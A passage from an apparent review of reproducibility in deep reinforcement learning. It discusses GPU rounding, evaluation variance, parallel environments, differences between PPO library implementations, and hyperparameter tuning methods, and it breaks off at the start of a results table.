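The GPU row is the most surprising, since those five agents shared every seed. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A GPU divides a sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which they finish can change from run to run. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the agents played identically for tens of thousands of steps before rounding differences led one of them to choose a different action, and from then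 on they learned from different data.

The table does not give a reliable ranking of the sources. A standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed scores has a 95 percent interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Nagarajan and colleagues could distinguish initial weights from GPU rounding only at a 10 percent significance level, and could not distinguish initial weights from exploration. The game-randomness group also played a harder version of Breakout, in which the console repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. No group let every source vary at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the ordinary variation each one causes. It does show that a single source, even rounding, can produce a visible spread.

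### One trained agent, many scores

Nagarajan and colleagues removed luck during testing, whereas Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured it in *Let's Play Again*. They trained three algorithms from OpenAI Baselines (PPO, ACKTR and A2C) on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games.

The mean described many of the results poorly. On Breakout, the PPO agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, although the summary "209.3 ± 3.2" looks precise. If the standard error of 3.2 treats all 1,000 games as independent, the standard deviation of single-game scores was about 100 points. On Q\*bert, the A2C agents' scores formed two clusters, and the mean of 2425 fell between them, where agents rarely scored. On Space Invaders, scores formed two clusters only when Clary and colleagues pooled them across seeds.

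In one case, all ten agents had nearly the same wide distribution of scores. Testing each on only a few games would have given ten different averages, and a researcher might have attributed the differences to the training seeds. In continuous control, by contrast, scores were found to vary much less between episodes than between runs, so whether extra computation is better used for testing or for more training runs depends on the task. Testing takes little computation because it requires no further training.

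Clary and colleagues also warn that choosing the agent with the highest observed score favors erratic agents over good ones. As with tuning, the remedy is to report new scores, measured after the agent is chosen.

### What an experiment manager can change

There is little direct evidence on how experiment managers affect reported results. Researchers have measured the effects of some choices that a manager makes or carries out, usually with one library and a few tasks. Other choices could affect results through a plausible mechanism, but researchers have not measured those effects. No study has compared two managers running the same algorithm with everything else equal.

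#### Parallel environments: a measured effect

Most training programs run many copies of the environment at once to save time. For PPO this also changes the learning problem, because the batch of experience behind each policy update has a size of

batch = number of environments × steps per environment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (2026) notes that Stable Baselines3 works this way. With 8 environments and 128 steps each, a common Atari default, the batch holds 1,024 steps, and a budget of 100 million steps allows about 98,000 rounds of collecting and updating. Raising the number of environments to 128 for speed, without changing anything else, increases the batch to 16,384 steps and reduces the number of rounds to about 6,100.

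In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) kept PPO's batch size constant to isolate the effect of how it collects data. They compared 8 environments running for 128 steps each with 128 environments running for 8 steps each, on ten Atari games with five seeds. With 128 environments, the interquartile mean was higher and the agents visited a wider range of game states. They saw the same tendency on three simulated robot tasks and two games with generated levels. For PQN, a relative of DQN, the number of environments made little difference to the score.

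When the batch grows too, the effect can go either way. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, explain this by treating each round of PPO as one step of a noisy search. A larger batch gives a better estimate of which changes will raise the return, but it also means fewer rounds per million environment steps, and PPO limits how far each round can move the policy. If each round has too little data, the policy's return soon hovers around a mediocre level. Too much data per round lets the policy improve steadily, but training may use up its step budget before the policy gets good. More environments are therefore a better choice for longer training runs.

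This fits the results in *Group Policy Gradient* (2025), where more environments raised the score after 200 rounds but generally lowered it for a fixed number of environment steps. The effect of adding environments depends on whether runs are compared at equal rounds, steps or hours.

A setting tied to the number of environments can also distort a comparison between algorithms. The paper that introduced the SAPG method compared it with PPO on difficult robot tasks, using 24,576 environments. It increased the minibatch, the portion of data used for one gradient step, from the usual 16,384 to 98,304. When Beukman and colleagues restored the usual value for both methods and changed nothing else, both improved and SAPG's lead over PPO shrank.

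*Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest drop. The team followed the moolib library's instructions for scaling from one GPU to eight, which raised the number of environments from 256 to 2,048. Training finished in 27 minutes, but the median Atari score fell from about 140 percent of the human reference to 28.5 percent.

Other, less controlled studies suggest the same. In *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), success rates on a walking task differed between runs with 4 and 32 parallel workers, with three seeds per setting. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) reports that on one navigation task, using about 8,000 environments gave rewards similar to the standard setting, and the agent kept better to its safety limit.

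#### Asynchronous collection: measured on one game

In some systems, parallel workers called actors play games using copies of the policy while a separate program, the learner, updates the policy and sends them new versions. An actor may receive a new version in the middle of a game, so the mix of policies in its data depends on the relative speed of the machines.

Huang and colleagues tested this with IMPALA, a widely used algorithm of this type, on the game Pong. Using the same hyperparameters throughout, they trained ten seeds normally and ten more with a one-second pause after each learner update, to imitate slower hardware. Within a 240-step stretch of play, the policy changed 12 or 13 times without the pause but only once with it. The learning curves of the two groups differed visibly.

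This is the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of scheduling, but Huang and colleagues chose long stretches, small batches and 80 actors to magnify the effect. Under ordinary settings, the same code gave similar scores on two hardware set-ups. Moolib's curves differed between one GPU and eight, even though both used 256 environments. However, those curves are based on three seeds per game, and Huang and colleagues had already seen three lucky moolib runs on Asteroids that ten more seeds did not match.

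They fix this by making the two programs wait for each other, so that the learner always trains on data from the second-latest policy. A slow machine then takes longer but produces the same mix of data. This did not noticeably hurt IMPALA, but PPO learned less from each step than when collection and learning took turns.

#### GPU simulators: measured in the physics, not in the scores

Many robotics studies now simulate thousands of robots on a single GPU. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven such simulators give the same result when a run is repeated. In each simulator, they ran 16 parallel copies of a scene in which a steel ball rolls down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, and recorded the cubes' positions after five seconds. They ran the scene ten times with fixed seeds and no deliberate randomness.

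Four simulators (Isaac Lab, ManiSkill, Genesis and MJX) gave the same overall result every time, to the precision reported. In the other three, the positions of the 2 cm wide cubes differed between runs by an average of 1.4 cm (MuJoCo Playground), 2.2 cm (MuJoCo Warp) and 11.5 cm (Madrona). Madrona's figure is partly due to a separate fault that let its cubes slide much too far. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the 16 copies within a run differed from one another by more than 4 cm, although they had started identical.

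Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding, which collisions amplify. They used one computer and trained no agents, so the effect on a learning curve is unknown. Their result for Isaac Lab may not apply to related software. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) warns that a fixed seed does not guarantee identical runs in Isaac Gym, the predecessor of Isaac Lab.

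#### Checkpoints and default settings: measured effects

An experiment manager may keep the last saved policy or the best one, and this choice can change the score. In the five groups with some randomness in Nagarajan and colleagues' table, the mean best score was 12 to 21 percent higher than the mean final score for the same runs. Each best score was the highest of 80 tests, so part of the gain is the selection effect that Agarwal and colleagues found in CURL's published results.

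Default settings can affect reported results. Huang and colleagues ran moolib with its own default Atari wrappers and with those of another package, under comparable settings. Moolib's wrappers gave lower mean and median scores but nearly the same interquartile mean. The paper that introduced moolib had ranked it above another implementation of IMPALA. When Huang and colleagues ran both with the same wrappers, the other implementation had the higher median, and they think the difference in environment settings probably explains the reversal.

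#### Seeds, slow workers, stopped runs and crashes: mechanisms only

An experiment manager has to give every parallel worker its own stream of random numbers. The documentation of NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, warns against combining a run's seed and a worker's number into a single integer. If a manager adds them, for example, five runs with seeds 1 to 5 and workers numbered 0 to 7 have only 12 different streams among their 40 workers. The runs are meant to be independent but share many of their random numbers, which could make the spread between them look too small. The effect may be slight, since Reveron-Fonseca found that shared seeds did little to correlate two agents' scores, but nobody appears to have measured it in this setting.

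Time limits make the training data depend on the hardware. In *EnvDreamer* (2026), a system that generates virtual scenes for training, the scheduler caps the time for each update and discards experience from workers that miss the deadline. If complex scenes run more slowly, the agent will train on fewer of them. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem when training is limited to a fixed number of hours, since two runs with the same seed stop at different points if one machine is faster or less busy.

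Many tuners save computation by stopping runs that are behind. This is harmless if the researcher then trains the chosen configuration again and lets every run finish. If the reported average covers only the runs that weren't stopped, it has the same bias as reporting the best few runs. When a manager stops five of ten runs halfway and the ranking at that point would have held to the end, the reported mean rises by 0.74 standard deviations, as before. The average also leaves out runs that started slowly but would have finished well.

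Dropping or restarting a crashed run can inflate the mean score if the crash was a failure of the algorithm, as when its numbers grow without limit. If nine runs score 100 and a tenth fails and scores 0, the mean is 90. It becomes 100 if the experiment manager drops the failed run, and probably also if it restarts that run with a new seed. Readers cannot detect either choice unless a registry lists every run the manager launched. Crashes unrelated to performance, such as those caused by a power cut, do not bias the mean.

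### Why an exactly repeatable run can still mislead

A deterministic program makes the same run repeatable to the last bit, provided the hardware and software stay the same. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic DQN on a second machine, with a different GPU, operating system and library versions, it produced a different learning curve. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that GPU models divide the same calculation differently, so settings that force identical results on one model do not carry over to another. (In language model training, similar numerical mismatches can arise between the software that writes answers and the software that learns from them.)

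Exact repetition helps researchers find bugs and investigate surprising results. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that it lets a second team examine a false positive directly instead of guessing at hidden differences. They also suggest that removing nuisance noise helps statistical tests. That is true of a comparison under the chosen conditions, but fixing the seed limits the conclusion to that seed.

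In their experiments, the deterministic agent scored 146.7 in all five runs, while agents that differed only in their initial weights averaged 108.6. Rerunning the deterministic program on the original machine would reproduce the 146.7 but would not show how DQN performs from other initial weights, so the five identical runs count as one observation. Similarly, if Henderson and colleagues had made all ten TRPO runs deterministic, the false difference between the two groups would have reappeared in every rerun.

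The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a traceable experiment, a measured variance, and conclusions that do not depend on "a single hidden random seed", rather than bit-for-bit identical results. A researcher can also get repeatability, with some loss of speed, by recording the seed of every run and training with many different seeds.

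## Testing implementations of the same algorithm against each other

Rerunning one library's code with new seeds shows how much its scores vary, but checking whether the code matches the published algorithm requires a second implementation to compare it with. In an early comparison of this kind, Henderson and colleagues found large gaps between three libraries' versions of TRPO. Later studies used differential testing, a more systematic method borrowed from software engineering. The tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job and investigates wherever their outputs disagree.

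The main advantage of comparing implementations is that nobody has to know the right answer in advance. If two calculators give different answers for the same sum, at least one of them is wrong. When reinforcement learning implementations disagree, the cause may be a fault in the code, or it may be a detail the paper left open that two programmers settled differently. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because implementations copied from a common source also contain its mistakes.

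### Comparing programs whose scores are random

A reinforcement learning program gives different results from one seed to the next, so a tester can't just compare one output from each implementation. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) treated the configuration as the input and the spread of scores over several runs as the output. They trained each implementation five times per game, averaged the last 100 training episodes of each run, and normalised the result against a professional human tester's score. They computed stratified bootstrap intervals for their comparisons.

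The study's main measure is the probability of improvement. To compare libraries X and Y on one game, the study pairs every run of X with every run of Y and calculates the share of pairs that X wins, counting a tie as half a win. With five runs per library, there are 25 pairs, so 20 wins and no ties would give a probability of 0.8. The study averages this probability over all games and rates X as better if the average's whole confidence interval lies above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. The second condition is lenient because it requires only that a large advantage be plausible. For single games, the study uses analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether several groups of runs could share the same mean.

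### Hundal and colleagues' tests of DQN and PPO

Hundal and colleagues began with a pilot study of five DQN implementations on three Atari games, using the same hyperparameters for every implementation. The reference implementation came from Dopamine, a Google library, and DQN's inventors had vouched for it. Most of the others had lower final scores or varied more between runs than the reference.

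Hundal and colleagues found two differences between the source code of Dopamine and Stable Baselines3. DQN takes a stack of recent frames as input, and at the start of an episode there aren't enough frames to fill it. Stable Baselines3 repeats the frame it has, while Dopamine fills the gaps with zeros. The second difference is in the exploration schedule. DQN takes random actions with a probability ε that shrinks during training. Stable Baselines3 starts shrinking ε immediately and Dopamine starts later, so the two agents explore at different rates at the same frame count. Hundal and colleagues thought this could explain why the learning curves rose at different speeds, but they didn't test it by changing the schedule.

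The main experiment tested PPO implementations from five libraries (OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou) on 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 runs. The whole study took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat the human reference in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15 percent.

Averaged over all games, the three strong libraries were indistinguishable. Game by game, however, they differed significantly in nine. Five of those games show the pattern:

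| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with the others' frame limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |

Nine games is probably an overcount, because testing 56 games at the 5 percent level would flag about three even if the three libraries were identical. Four of the nine (Atlantis, Double Dunk, Chopper Command and Krull) remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, so some of the differences are real.

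#### Tracing the causes

Hundal and colleagues read the code of the three strong libraries, found three inconsistencies, and removed each to see whether the scores converged. Two of them, the function that limits the size of each network update and Baselines' practice of averaging updates over several processes, made no difference.

The third was the maximum length of an episode. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped every game after 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, because of a default in the Gymnasium library. Baselines used the older Gym library, which allowed longer episodes. Giving Baselines the same limit removed the significant differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. This limit, which is a setting of the environment and not part of the PPO algorithm, was the only cause that the study confirmed by experiment.

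The differences in six games remained unexplained, though only the one in Chopper Command would be significant after a Bonferroni correction. When Hundal and colleagues reported their findings, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more inconsistencies, in the handling of time limits and in value clipping, that might explain these differences.

The much larger gap between the two groups is only partly explained. Tianshou's developers traced the library's low scores to a misleading code example in its repository. Hundal and colleagues had followed each library's examples closely, as an ordinary user would, so the scores reflect both the library and its documentation. Nobody has explained RLlib's PPO scores, and Hundal and colleagues concede they may have configured RLlib wrongly.

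#### Changing the library under a published result

Hundal and colleagues tested whether such differences can change a study's conclusions by repeating part of a 2017 paper by Islam and others that recommended settings for DDPG. They kept the task, HalfCheetah, but used the Stable Baselines3 implementation of DDPG.

In the original paper, a network with layers of 400 and 300 units beat two smaller ones, but with the new code it only tied with a network of two 100-unit layers. Leaving rewards unscaled worked best in the original paper, but with the new code all three reward scales tied. A batch size of 128 beat 64 and 32 in both.

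Hundal and colleagues say that two of three outcomes "flipped", but in both cases a clear win became a tie, not a loss. With five runs per setting on a task where DDPG's scores vary widely, a tie may only mean the experiment was too small to detect the difference. They also compared their runs with the published figures instead of rerunning the original code, so new seeds or newer software could have contributed to the change. The experiment shows that the paper's advice may not apply in another library, but it doesn't establish that the DDPG code is the reason.

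Many researchers assume that implementations of the same algorithm are interchangeable. Hundal and colleagues searched the 2023 NeurIPS and ICML papers for titles containing "reinforcement learning" and references to at least two popular libraries. They identified 23 papers that made this assumption: ten from NeurIPS, six from ICML and seven from other venues. Some used a library other than the original. Others took the same algorithm from different libraries for different parts of one experiment, which is riskier because a difference between the parts could come from the code. The search doesn't show how common the assumption is, or that any of the 23 papers reached a wrong conclusion.

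### Five choices inside PPO

PPO is a useful case because its implementation details are unusually well documented. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists 13 that apply to every task, nine for Atari, nine for robot control, and six for special cases. Some are missing from the paper that introduced PPO. Even the original library, OpenAI Baselines, doesn't provide a single correct result to compare against. Its PPO scored 275 on the game Breakout in the 2017 paper, 114 in the documentation of a 2018 revision, and 409 in the blog post's own run of the final version.

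Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built one program with switches for more than 50 implementation choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They varied related choices together at random and scored each option by the 95th percentile of its results, roughly what a researcher would get by trying 20 configurations and keeping the best. Janssens (2025), in *How Stable are Baselines*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared the source code of Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL.

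In each round, PPO collects a batch of experience and calculates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the value network predicted. It then goes through the batch several times, one minibatch at a time, making actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Baselines normalizes advantages separately for each minibatch, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation so that the scale of the rewards matters less. If four actions have advantages of 1, 2, 3 and 6, normalizing them together gives about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If the first two are in one minibatch and the last two in another, the results are −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the update makes the action with advantage 2 more likely and the one with advantage 3 less likely. With minibatches of realistic size, the two methods give much closer results, and Andrychowicz and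 colleagues found that normalizing per minibatch had little effect.

**Value clipping.** The PPO paper trains the value network to reduce the squared gap between its estimate V and a target T. Baselines instead uses

loss = max[(V − T)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − T)²]

where V_old is the estimate from before the round and the clip function keeps V within ε of it. Take V_old = 10, T = 20 and ε = 0.2. If V has risen to 11, the two terms are 81 and 96. The larger one uses the clipped value of 10.2, which stays the same if V moves slightly, so this example stops pushing V upward. If V has instead drifted the wrong way, to 9, the terms are 121 and 104, and the larger, unclipped one pulls it back.

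According to Janssens, CleanRL and TorchRL follow Baselines in using the larger of the clipped and unclipped value losses, while Stable Baselines3 uses only the clipped loss. In Stable Baselines3, an example stops correcting the value estimate once the estimate moves outside the clipping range. Two users who both report "value clipping, 0.2" may therefore be running different algorithms. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried.

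A robot's joint angles may vary between −1 and 1 while its velocities reach 10 or more, and the larger numbers can dominate what the network learns. Many implementations therefore scale each observation input by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation, then cut off extreme values. Andrychowicz and colleagues found scaling observations crucial on every task except Hopper. A policy trained this way is incomplete if it is saved without the running statistics.

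**Learning-rate decay.** In Baselines' robot-control settings, the learning rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over the planned length of training. After a million steps, it is zero in a one-million-step run but still 0.0002 in a three-million-step run, so the middle of a long learning curve isn't comparable with the end of a short one. Andrychowicz and colleagues measured small gains from decay on four of five tasks, the largest being 15 percent on Ant, a four-legged robot.

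Baselines multiplies the initial weights of the policy's last layer by 0.01 and those of the hidden layers by about 1.41. The untrained agent's average action is therefore close to zero whatever it observes, and its early behavior comes mostly from random exploration. In tests by Andrychowicz and colleagues, shrinking the last layer's initial weights raised performance on the Humanoid task by 66 percent, but papers rarely mention it. Such details are also easy to misdescribe. Janssens gives the output scales of the policy and value networks in Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL the other way round, probably by mistake, since both libraries follow Baselines closely.

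The three libraries in the thesis differ in most of these defaults:

| Choice for robot-control tasks | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | TorchRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage normalization | on | on | on |
| Value clipping | off | on | off |
| Observation scaling | off | on | off |
| Learning-rate decay | off | on | on |

### When the details outweigh the algorithm

If such details raise scores, a new algorithm may look better than an old one because the new one's code contains more of them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this for PPO and its predecessor TRPO in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. PPO's advantage was thought to come from a simpler way of limiting each policy update. The researchers identified nine additions in the Baselines code for PPO that were missing from the Baselines code for TRPO, including reward scaling and four of the five choices above.

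"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" compares standard PPO and TRPO with two variants, PPO without its code-level optimizations (PPO-M) and TRPO with them (TRPO+). Each average includes at least 80 agents.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them (PPO-M) | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them (TRPO+) | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
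| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

A conventional comparison of the first row with the last would show PPO leading by 470 points on Hopper. The lead is 99 points when neither algorithm has the additions and 47 when both do. On Humanoid, TRPO scores higher than PPO once TRPO has the additions.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the core algorithm doesn't seem to have a significant effect on reward. That is too strong, since their 95 percent intervals for PPO and TRPO+ don't overlap on Walker2d or Humanoid. The comparison also favors TRPO+, because its additions came from a search for the best combination and included one that PPO lacked, while PPO kept the combination from Baselines. The results on these three tasks support well the narrower claim that the additions explain most of PPO's apparent advantage over plain TRPO.

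The additions also change how the algorithm behaves. PPO limits updates by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, but ratios exceeded the limit in all the versions tested on Humanoid. Another measure of how far the policy moves per update rose steadily in PPO-M, but in full PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell. A study of why PPO's updates stay small would therefore reach different conclusions depending on which of the two implementations it used.

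*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its hyperparameter settings than on its mathematics. It recommends describing explicitly how the mathematics maps onto the code.

### Whether rankings survive a change of library

Differences in scores between libraries would matter less if every library ranked the algorithms in the same order. Janssens tested whether three libraries do this for PPO, SAC and TD3 on eight MuJoCo tasks. Each implementation ran under four configurations (the original papers' settings and each library's defaults) with five seeds, for a total of 1,440 runs.

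The ranking of the algorithms mostly stayed the same when all three libraries used the same configuration, with exceptions on Swimmer and Walker2d. When each library used its own defaults, the ranking arguably changed in half of the comparisons. If researchers report only that they "used the default PPO and SAC", their conclusion may therefore depend on the library.

This is one student's thesis, with many comparisons and few seeds for each, so individual results deserve little weight. The shared configurations also differed in places, because Janssens held a setting constant if any library didn't expose it. For example, TD3's network had layers of 400 and 300 units in Stable Baselines3, but 256 and 256 in the others. The code analysis is more useful. It shows, for example, that "total timesteps" means different things in different libraries. With eight parallel environments and a budget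 of one million, Stable Baselines3's TD3 collects one million steps of experience, while CleanRL's collects eight million.

Janssens did not test the differences one at a time, so the explanations for particular gaps are guesses. CleanRL's PPO treats running out of time as a failure, the mistake described earlier for CartPole, yet it scored higher than the other two libraries at balancing a double pendulum. Janssens suspects that the time-limit handling is the reason. If so, a fault raised the score, which shows why a score is a poor test of correctness. The implementation in the ICLR Blog Track post deliberately reproduces the same flaw from Baselines to match the original results.

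### Would tuning remove the differences?

Arguably, many of these differences are defaults rather than faults, and a fair test would tune each library before comparing them. Hundal and colleagues gave all five libraries the settings from the PPO paper, whose authors had worked with Baselines. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL were modeled on a later version of Baselines. The three strong libraries were therefore the most likely to suit those settings, and their agreement is not independent evidence that they are correct.

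Tianshou's results support this reply. It did badly on Breakout in Hundal and colleagues' test, but its own published benchmark gives a score of about 400, level with Stable Baselines3 and the final version of Baselines. That figure comes from a single seed, but a broken PPO implementation would be unlikely to reach it. RLlib's published score is only 201, after more than twice as much training, so its PPO implementation may still be broken.

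However, tuning cannot remove every difference between implementations. No value of ε makes Stable Baselines3's clipping formula equivalent to CleanRL's, and users cannot tune a setting that their library doesn't expose. In *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (2022), where agents looked for bugs in a game, one implementation of A2C found 19 percent fewer bugs than the versions in two general-purpose libraries. According to Janssens, the study attributed differences between frameworks to the number of hyperparameters each lets users adjust.

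Three studies tuned settings while varying the code, but each worked mainly within a single code base. Engstrom and colleagues tried all 16 on-off combinations of four additions and searched for the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, learning-rate decay and initialization still mattered after that search. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a scoring rule that allows for a small search over related settings. By that standard, observation scaling and initialization mattered a lot, while advantage normalization hardly mattered.

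In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) compared plain PPO with six variants that normalize advantages, value targets or observations in different ways. They tested each of the seven versions with 625 hyperparameter configurations on five simulated robots, running each combination 200 times, for over 4.3 million runs in total.

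One definition of an algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity is its average score when tuned separately for each task, minus its average score with the best single configuration for all tasks. Suppose configuration A has normalised scores of 1.0 and 0.4 on two tasks, and configuration B has 0.5 and 0.9. Using A for the first task and B for the second gives an average of 0.95. Using either configuration for both tasks gives 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

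All three forms of advantage normalization improved PPO's tuned score, but they also made PPO more sensitive to its hyperparameters, so part of the benefit is available only to researchers who tune for every task. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. Observation scaling had a negligible effect on the score, although Andrychowicz and colleagues had found it crucial. The two studies used different simulators and searched different settings, so neither result shows how observation scaling affects PPO in general. Adkins and colleagues also excluded configurations that failed in more than 10 percent of runs and ignored failed runs of the remaining ones, which probably makes every variant look somewhat more reliable than it is.

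This evidence doesn't show how much of the difference between libraries comes from faults in the code and how much from different default settings. No study appears to have given each library an equal tuning budget, compared the best configurations on fresh seeds, and then removed the remaining code differences one by one. Hundal and colleagues' results show that scores from different libraries are not comparable under the same nominal settings, and many papers use the libraries this way. Their experiment doesn't show whether the libraries differ in the best scores they can reach.

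Running the missing experiment with 20 configurations per library and game, and five runs of each, would take 28,000 PPO runs, 20 times the original 1,400, before the final comparison began. Using fewer games would avoid most of these runs, but Hundal and colleagues calculated that even a five-game subset chosen to represent the whole Atari suite would have missed the differences in six of their nine games.

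## Hyperparameter sweeps with live environments

Comparisons between libraries mostly keep hyperparameters fixed, but sweeps train agents with many configurations in live environments, which respond to the agent's actions. Sweeps can show how much of a score comes from tuning, and whether a configuration chosen on one set of seeds or tasks works on another.

Reinforcement learning algorithms have more hyperparameters to tune than they used to. Adkins and colleagues count 16 in DQN, 24 in PPO, 25 in Rainbow and 41 in DreamerV3, a 2023 algorithm that learns a model of its environment. These counts exclude the size and shape of the networks.

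### How the tuners work

Grid search trains an agent with every combination of a few hand-picked values. With n values for each of m hyperparameters, it needs nᵐ runs, so three values for each of seven hyperparameters take 2,187 runs. The researcher has to guess ranges that contain the good values. Configurations that learn slowly at first do well enough under grid search if every configuration gets a full-length run, but that many runs leave little compute for extra seeds.

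Random search draws each configuration at random from the allowed ranges. Nine runs on a three-by-three grid of learning rate and one other setting try only three learning rates, while nine random draws try nine. This helps if the learning rate matters and the other setting doesn't. If 5 percent of all configurations are good, 60 draws have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

Recognizing a good configuration is harder because the scores are noisy. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN 250 times on CartPole with one library's default settings. About 70 percent of the runs clustered around a return of 20 and the rest around 250. A tuner that runs this configuration once has a roughly 30 percent chance of scoring it near 250, although its mean return is about 89.

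Bayesian search uses the finished trials to choose the next one. Some versions fit a model that predicts the score of an untried configuration. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which the tuning library Optuna offers, instead sorts the finished trials into a good group and the rest. It then proposes values x for which the ratio

l(x) / g(x)

is high, where l is the density of x among the good trials and g its density among the others. Suppose 4 of the 5 best trials used a learning rate near 0.0003, but only 5 of the other 20 did. The ratio there is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2, so TPE samples more values nearby. This works if similar values give similar scores. The common version treats each hyperparameter separately and can miss two values that only work together. A lucky run also joins the good group and pulls later trials toward it.

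#### Stopping weak trials early

Many tuners save time by abandoning trials that look poor. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), a study of agents that attack simulated computer networks, tuned each algorithm with 250 TPE trials of up to 5 million steps. Optuna tested each agent after every million steps and, from the second test on, could stop a trial that scored below the median of earlier trials at the same point.

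Hyperband makes such cuts in rounds. It might train 25 configurations for 1/25 of the full length, then the best five for 1/5, and the best one to the end. Each round takes as much training as one full run, so the tuner tries 25 configurations with the compute of three full runs. DEHB adds an evolutionary step that builds new configurations from the differences between earlier ones. It also drops the shortest round each time it repeats the procedure, which gives configurations that learn slowly at first a somewhat better chance in later repeats.

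All these methods assume that the ranking of settings early in training resembles the ranking at the end, which may not be true. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, trained 20 PPO agents under each of four settings in a simulated network defense task. Agents under two of the settings, one with a different learning rate and one with a different discount factor (the weight on future rewards), were still improving when the experiment ended at 2.5 million steps.

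#### Changing settings during a run

Population-based training (PBT) trains a group of agents in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters. It periodically replaces the worst agents with copies of the best, including their network weights, and then changes the copies' hyperparameters. This produces both a trained agent and a hyperparameter schedule, such as a learning rate that starts high and ends low. The original version changes hyperparameters at random, while a variant called PB2 chooses them with a statistical model and so can work with as few as four agents.

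PBT selects configurations by how much they raise the score in the next interval, so it can discard one that would help only later in training. Luck also has more opportunities to affect the result, because an agent that is ahead by chance passes on its weights as well as its settings. After 20 rounds of copying, the final agent may descend from a long series of lucky agents. A new agent trained from scratch on the same schedule does not benefit from this repeated selection.

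### The 2023 comparison of tuners

Theresa Eimer, Marius Lindauer and Roberta Raileanu tested several of these tuners in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. They first varied one hyperparameter at a time in DQN, PPO and SAC, using the Stable Baselines3 code and five seeds per value. The tasks were two classic control problems (Acrobot and Pendulum), two small grid worlds, and three robot control tasks in the Brax simulator.

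Nearly every hyperparameter mattered, as the worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters usually dominated, but which ones depended on the task. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot and the clipping range mattered most on Pendulum. Omi and colleagues found a similar pattern in offline learning, where one to three hyperparameters were important and often changed with the dataset. Tasks also differ in how sensitive they are. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026), HalfCheetah was the most sensitive of four tasks, while InvertedPendulum, a simple balancing problem, stayed stable over most of the ranges.

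When Eimer and colleagues varied a hyperparameter, average scores changed smoothly, and good configurations tended to learn quickly. Both patterns help automated tuners, including those that stop trials early. But scores on single seeds sometimes collapsed or jumped, and some of the best individual runs came from configurations with poor medians.

#### Tuning seeds and fresh seeds

They then gave random search, DEHB and PB2 a budget of ten full runs each and retrained the chosen configurations on seeds the tuners had not used. The table shows PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum, with the full set of hyperparameters tuned. The numbers are costs, so lower is better, and Acrobot's cost cannot exceed 500.

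| Tuner | Seeds per configuration | Acrobot, tuning seeds | Acrobot, fresh seeds | Pendulum, tuning seeds | Pendulum, fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
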